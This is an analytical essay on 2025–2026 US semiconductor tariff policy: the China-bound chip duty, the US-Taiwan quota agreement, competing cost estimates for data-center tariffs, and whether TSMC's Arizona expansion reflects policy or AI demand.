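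The first-phase tariff makes more sense as a way to collect money on sales to China. Trump had said he would let companies sell certain advanced chips there if the US government received 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration collects the money when the chips enter the United States.

According to White & Case, the chips are made outside the United States, and a licensing rule that took effect with the tariff requires an independent US laboratory to test them before they can go to China. Importing them for the test triggers the duty, and none of the exemptions applies because the chips will not be used in the United States. On an accelerator with a declared value of $30,000, the government would collect $7,500. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later re-export, but the proclamation rules that out.

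To get a license, the seller must also show that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers. Those conditions protect American buyers more directly than the tariff does. A duty on chips passing through to China seems unlikely to do much to encourage domestic manufacturing, though Trump claims in his proclamation that it will.

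### How the tariff offset would work for Taiwan

The clearest guide to the tariff offset is the agreement that the United States and Taiwan signed on 15 January 2026, the day the first duty took effect. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion in new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, companies that build chip plants in the United States will get duty-free import quotas under any future Section 232 chip tariff. While a plant is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times capacity.

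Suppose a company plans an American plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips). During construction, it could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free. If its American customers wanted 60,000, it would pay a reduced rate on the last 10,000. Once the plant was finished, the duty-free quota would drop to 30,000, but with 20,000 from its own plant the company could still supply 50,000 without paying duty.

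To avoid the tariff entirely in the long run, a company would have to make in America 40 percent of what it sells there. Lutnick also described a much more ambitious 40 percent goal to CNBC, saying Washington wanted that share of Taiwan's supply chain in the United States. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that would not happen. His ministry expects Taiwan to make about 80 percent of the most advanced chips in 2036, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

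The larger multiple during construction helps companies that have started building but can't yet supply customers from the new plant. It could also reward delay, because chips cost more to make in an American plant than in Taiwan, and a company that never finished building could keep importing the full 50,000. Commerce has to approve the construction period, so how long a company could delay depends largely on how strict Commerce is.

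Commerce's fact sheet also does not define capacity, which matters because a wafer of AI processors is worth far more than a wafer of simple chips. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's lead negotiator, said the agreement set no deadline for the $250 billion. It was unclear whether that total included the $165 billion TSMC had already pledged. If it did, only $85 billion would be new.

A wider trade agreement in February confirmed that Taiwan would get preferential treatment, subject to review by the Taiwanese legislature, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. But in May Cheng was still asking Washington to confirm the benefits before it imposed any tariff. Each company had yet to negotiate its quota and the products it covered, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reported. The choice of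 products matters because a quota for loose chips would not help much if the United States taxed finished servers.

### The case for a broader tariff

Lutnick described his preferred second phase in a CNBC interview on 2 September 2026. "If you build here, you don't pay," he said, and companies that don't build should expect to pay for access to the American market. He called the policy "targeted" and compared it to the administration's treatment of drug companies, which got tariff relief for manufacturing in America, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The tariff itself would be broad, as Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* shows, and the exemptions would make it targeted. Politico had reported the week before that one option would also cover laptops, game consoles and data-center servers. Another idea was to set separate rates and quotas for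 each country.

This approach is appealing because it uses access to a huge market to get factories built without paying companies to build them, and companies that cooperate pay no tariff. The security argument is also serious. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to a figure that the tariff's opponents also cite, so a war or blockade there could cut off the supply of AI accelerators.

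Servers are also worth including in the tariff. CSIS found that about 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products. A tariff on loose chips alone would push assembly out of the country, because it would raise costs for a company assembling servers in Texas while its competitor in Mexico could ship finished ones across the border duty-free.

Lutnick's slogan doesn't specify who has to build, though. An Nvidia server might contain processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and be assembled in Mexico. TSMC's Arizona factories might qualify the processors for tariff relief, but not necessarily the memory or the server.

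### What it would cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The trade group's members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, all large buyers of AI servers. The paper assumes a 25 percent tariff on both chips and servers, with no relief for data centers or for companies that build in America. Computing equipment makes up 78 percent of data-center spending, and CCIA assumed that 80 percent of that equipment is imported. Multiplying the three percentages gives a tax equal to 15.6 percent of data-center spending.

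CCIA applied this to $2.25 trillion of planned spending from 2026 to 2030 and got a tariff bill of $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year. This part of the estimate is plausible, because a 25 percent tariff on all $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have come to almost $36 billion.

The $90 billion is a separate estimate of the economic output lost when companies cancel data centers, move them abroad or delay them past 2030. CCIA assumed these changes would affect 10 percent of spending by big cloud companies using their own money, 40 percent of spending by developers that rely on debt, and 20 percent of the rest. Weighted by size, these come to 20 percent of the total, or $450 billion over five years, an average of $90 billion a year. CCIA then treated each dollar of lost spending as a dollar of lost GDP. Using a rule of thumb that links output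 to unemployment, it converted the loss into 243,000 jobs at risk.

The result depends heavily on the 40 percent figure, which is a judgment. Halving it would cut the annual loss from $90 billion to $63 billion. CCIA justified the figure by comparing the 15.6 percent cost increase with the 11 to 19 percent returns that investors in these projects expect, and concluded that the tariff would use up roughly the whole margin. But the cost increase happens once, while the return is earned every year. A project with steady income that would have earned 15 percent a year for ten years would still earn about 11 percent if it cost 15.6 percent more. Borrowing would make the drop larger, so some projects would surely fail, but the comparison doesn't show that 40 percent would.

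CCIA also mentions that almost half of the data centers planned for 2026 already face delays because of shortages of other equipment. CCIA presents this as a sign of how fragile the projects are, but it could equally mean that some of the delays CCIA attributes to the tariff would happen anyway. The study does not count any benefit from the tariff revenue.

Other estimates vary widely. The longer CSIS study, which CCIA funded, put the added cost of a 100 percent tariff with no exemptions at $1.4 trillion. That figure assumes every chip in the buildout is imported. Elsewhere the study uses an import share of 60 percent, which would lower the figure to about $860 billion. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) modeled how a tariff on chip imports would raise the prices of computers, phones and AI tools, leading people to buy fewer of them. The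 lowest figure comes from *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff*, by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank.

| Study | Tariff | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 100 percent, no exemptions | $1.4 trillion added to data-center costs by 2030 |
| CSIS | 100 percent, Taiwan exempt | $379 billion added by 2030 |
| CSIS | Companies investing in US manufacturing exempt | "minimal" |
| ITIF | 25 percent on chip imports | $1.6 trillion of GDP over ten years |
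| CCIA | 25 percent on chips and servers, no exemptions | $90 billion of GDP a year |
| American Action Forum | 25 percent, many exemptions | $4 billion in higher costs |

These figures measure different things, but the exemptions matter at least as much as the rate. Lutnick's tariff would exempt companies that build in America, so critics who cite the $90 billion against him are mostly criticizing a tariff he has not proposed. Even the study CCIA paid for found that a tariff with that exemption would add little to the cost of data centers.

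If a pledge is enough to earn tariff relief, nearly every large chip company will make one, and the tariff will put little pressure on any of them to finish a factory. If Commerce insists on finished factories instead, AI companies will pay the duty for years while they wait for American chips. CSIS suggests a reasonable compromise, which would exempt data center chips for five years and then phase in the tariff as American factories reach set levels of monthly output.

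### Where the second phase stands

The proclamation required Lutnick to update Trump by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-center chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The update was not public by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Lutnick may still have delivered it on time, because he only had to give it to the president. Section 232 also allows the president to take further action if negotiations have not produced an agreement within 180 days of the proclamation, a period that ended on 13 July.

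Trump does not appear to have signed a broader chip duty by early December 2026. In an interview that November, he threatened tariffs of up to 200 percent on imported chips, but not for another two years, according to SETN's *台股失守3萬7！川普喊200%關稅點名台灣偷晶片 台積電德州建廠時間曝*. The delay would give companies some time to build factories before they had to pay. But the tariff would then start in late 2028, a few months before Trump leaves office. His successor could cancel it without asking Congress, so a company deciding now whether to build a factory has to guess whether the tariff will last.

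## Effects on the supply of AI chips made in the United States

Lutnick says the administration's policies are already bringing chipmaking back to the United States. On 4 December 2026, he and Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, in Phoenix. Lutnick said there that when Trump took office, American factories made less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans used. He said the share was headed to 40 percent and then 50 percent, The Independent reported.

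At the ceremony, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced a $100 billion investment, and Trump said this took the company's total to $365 billion. TSMC then said Wei meant the $100 billion it had already announced in July, so the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House continued to use the $365 billion figure. TSMC's figure is the better one to use because the company would be spending the money.

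### What the percentages count

Lutnick's 2 percent figure is plausible for leading-edge chips. Commerce has defined these as chips made with "5-nanometer" or newer processes, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The United States made no such chips at commercial scale in 2022, and TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production only in late 2024.

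Lutnick's Section 232 report found that the country "fully manufactures" about 10 percent of the chips it requires. That figure covers every kind of chip, including the older types in cars and appliances, so both it and the 2 percent figure can be right. But EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026), published two days after the ceremony, reported that he applied the 2 percent to all chips. If he did mean all chips, he contradicted his own department.

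The word "fully" also makes a big difference. The United States had 10 percent of the world's chip capacity in 2022 and uses about a quarter of the world's chips, which suggests that American factories could already supply around 40 percent of the country's needs. This estimate is very rough because capacity and use are measured in different units. Part of the gap between 40 percent and 10 percent presumably comes from chips that start in an American factory and go to Asia for packaging.

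Lutnick has used the 40 percent figure for several different goals. In December 2025 the Taipei Times reported that he wanted American sources to supply 40 to 50 percent of the chips the US consumes. A month later he was talking about 40 percent of Taiwan's entire supply chain. In a CNBC interview in September 2026, he said Taiwan had agreed to make 40 percent of its chips in the United States. Quartz reported that Taiwan had rejected an earlier proposal to split production for the American market evenly, saying it "would not agree to such conditions."

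The reports of his December 2026 remarks give no date for either target. 3DTested's earlier *Washington's ambition for a 50/50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan* gave the administration's deadline for passing 40 percent as the end of Trump's term, in January 2029.

Independent forecasts measure the US share of world capacity instead:

| Forecast | What it counts | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association, May 2024 | Logic chips below 10 nanometers | 28% by 2032 |
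| TrendForce, March 2025 | Advanced chips | 22% by 2030 |
| TrendForce, later estimate | Advanced chips | 28% by 2030 |

The first comes from Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*. The other two are by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, as reported in I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* and by SemiMedia.

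American factories with 28 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity could supply half of what Americans use, as long as Americans used no more than 56 percent of the world total. Lutnick's 50 percent is therefore believable for around 2030, provided he is counting processor wafers and not finished products. His definition also gets easier to meet every year, because a 5-nanometer chip will still count as "leading-edge" when it is several generations old. The 2029 deadline looks much harder to meet, since few of the promised factories will be running by then.

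### Making an AI accelerator in America

Wafers are only part of an AI accelerator. A foundry prints the processors on silicon. A memory company makes chips and stacks them into high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base, and an electronics manufacturer builds the finished accelerators into servers.

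TSMC now does the first step of AI chip production in the United States, making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators at its Arizona site, according to Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*. When TSMC announced its first factory there in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month. By comparison, Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, put TSMC's worldwide target for its 3-nanometer process alone at 165,000 a month. TSMC expects to start 3-nanometer production in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Nvidia designed Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for a 3-nanometer process, so the first Arizona factory can't make Rubin's processors.

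Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor, which it makes in Arizona on its 18A process, reached the market in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC's first comparable 2-nanometer product was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Reaching the market first is an achievement for American manufacturing, but Panther Lake is Intel's own product, and making it doesn't show that Intel can run a successful foundry for other companies.

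Intel's known outside customers for 18A include Microsoft, which signed up in February 2024, and Amazon, which agreed that September to have Intel make a chip for connecting AI processors. Both agreements came before Lutnick took office. When Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, the two companies agreed to develop products together, but Nvidia did not commit to using Intel's foundry. Samsung won a clearer AI order in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract to have its next AI chips made at Samsung's unfinished factory in Taylor, Texas.

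High-bandwidth memory is the biggest gap in the American supply of AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, and Micron, the only large American memory company, relies on its Asian plants. When Micron announced its $200 billion plan in June 2025, it expected its first new Idaho factory to start producing memory in 2027. It planned to bring packaging for high-bandwidth memory to the United States only after finishing two factories in Idaho. SK Hynix is planning a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will stack and package memory, so the memory chips themselves can still come from South Korea. When it announced the project, it aimed to start mass production in 2028.

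Advanced packaging in the United States is not much further along. TSMC does CoWoS, the packaging method that Nvidia uses, in Taiwan, and Zeng put its target at 125,000 wafers a month. TSMC plans to build two packaging plants in Arizona, but in January 2026 it was still applying for permits for the first. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a $7 billion site nearby in October 2025 and expected production to begin in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, so it could be the quickest domestic option for a company willing to redesign its accelerator around Intel's methods.

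Server assembly is easier to move because it takes less specialized equipment. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plants in Houston with Foxconn and in Fort Worth with Wistron, and expected both to reach mass production within 12 to 15 months. But the United States still imports a large volume of servers, which suggests that foreign plants do most of the assembly.

By the "fully manufactures" standard in Lutnick's report, the US share of Nvidia's top accelerators is still essentially zero, because the memory comes from Asia. ABS News Service's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026) reports that national security officials have warned technology executives that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut off their chips. A blockade would also stop the accelerators that use processors made in Arizona, as long as those processors have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

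After TSMC's July announcement, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). Trump said the fifth Arizona factory would make 1.4-nanometer chips. Both could happen if Taiwan is making a newer generation of chips by the time the factory opens.

### Who gets the credit?

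In the US Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Secretary Lutnick on TSMC Investment Announcement*, from March 2025, Lutnick said the Biden-era grant had "encouraged" TSMC's first $65 billion of investment, but he attributed the next $100 billion to tariffs, which TSMC could avoid by building in America. When TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026, NIST called it a result of the January trade agreement with Taiwan.

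Critics point out that TSMC chose Arizona long before any of this, and that AI companies are desperate for chips. The dates help sort out some of these claims:

| Date | TSMC's total and plans | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn, one factory | Trump's first term, two years before the CHIPS Act |
| December 2022 | $40bn, two factories | CHIPS Act grants and 25% tax credit, four months old |
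| April 2024 | $65bn, three factories | Biden administration offers TSMC a $6.6bn grant |
| March 2025 | $165bn, adding three factories, two packaging plants and a research center | Trump threatens chip tariffs |
| January 2026 | $165bn, with $85bn more expected | Taiwan agreement and first-phase tariff, after the tax credit rises to 35% |
| April 2026 | Lutnick already cites $265bn | Tariff quotas for Taiwan promised but not settled |
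| July 2026 | TSMC announces $265bn, adding four factories | Same, with no broader chip duty |
| December 2026 | Still $265bn, fifth factory breaks ground | Tax credit closes to new projects at year-end |

Lutnick can't take credit for the first three factories, which include the only one making AI chips today, because TSMC had committed to all of them before he took office. The Taiwan agreement and the larger tax credit can't explain the March 2025 pledge, because both came later.

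The tariff threat could explain TSMC's faster expansion in the United States. TrendForce, which has no obvious reason to favor the administration, concluded at the time that trade tensions and tariffs had forced TSMC to speed up. But it also said that TSMC's original 2020 plan was for six factories, to reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk, and the March 2025 pledge brought the total to six. By that account, the tariff threat sped up a plan TSMC already had.

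The administration's case is better for TSMC's July 2026 pledge. When the Taiwan agreement was signed in January, Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) listed $85 billion of further TSMC investment to come, and the company later announced slightly more. Lutnick was already citing the new total in April, so TSMC can't have chosen it only because of the record results it published with the pledge in July.

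But TSMC had plenty of commercial reasons to expand. Its quarterly profit rose 77 percent from a year earlier, BTW Media reported, and it raised its worldwide capital spending forecast for 2026 to $60–64 billion. Wei said TSMC planned capacity with its customers and their customers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*).

TSMC needs more factories because of demand for AI, but that demand doesn't explain why it is putting so many of them in Arizona, where chips cost more to make. Subsidies, tariffs and pressure from American customers who worry about Taiwan all help explain the location. I expect that demand accounts for most of the expansion's size and policy for much of its location.

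Before Trump returned to office and Lutnick became commerce secretary, the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the United States would attract 28 percent of the world's chip investment between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9 percent without the CHIPS Act. The association represents companies that receive the subsidies, and the 9 percent figure comes from modeling a scenario that did not occur. The association also forecast that the United States would have 28 percent of advanced chip capacity by 2032. TrendForce later forecast the same share by 2030. The two forecasters may define advanced chips differently, but the comparison is consistent with recent policy and demand having accelerated a recovery that was already under way.

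The tax credit may also have influenced the date of the December ceremony. The Independent described the new factory as funded by the CHIPS Act, but TSMC's $6.6 billion grant supports the first three factories, not the fifth. The fifth could still benefit from the Act's tax credit if construction starts by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground 27 days before that deadline. The four factories announced in July average $25 billion each. If the fifth costs that much and all of it qualifies, the credit would be worth $8.75 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. The timing could be a coincidence, and construction can legally begin before a ceremony, but TSMC is unlikely to have ignored the deadline.

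### What AI developers have seen so far

AI developers are paying more for chips, mostly because demand exceeds supply. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports that TSMC raised its 2026 prices for 5-nanometer-class and newer processes, and that TrendForce expected those production lines to stay full through the end of the year. Zeng put the price increase at more than 5 percent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found that supplies of advanced processors were still tight in the second quarter. These conditions are worldwide and would probably be much the same without Lutnick's policies.

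AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. The effect on a server's price is smaller, because the processor wafer is only one of its costs. Some buyers may consider the extra cost reasonable for a second source of supply.

The first-phase tariff has probably had little effect on data-center plans, since importers don't pay it on most AI servers. The large losses in the industry studies are forecasts for a broader tariff.

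The next big addition to American supply should be TSMC's 3-nanometer factory, which the company announced in 2022 and has since moved forward from 2028 to 2027. TSMC pledged three more factories in March 2025, and TrendForce expected that month that they would begin mass production after 2030. TSMC has given no production dates for the four it added in July 2026. Even if Lutnick's policies persuaded TSMC to build all seven, AI developers may have to wait until the next decade for most of the chips.
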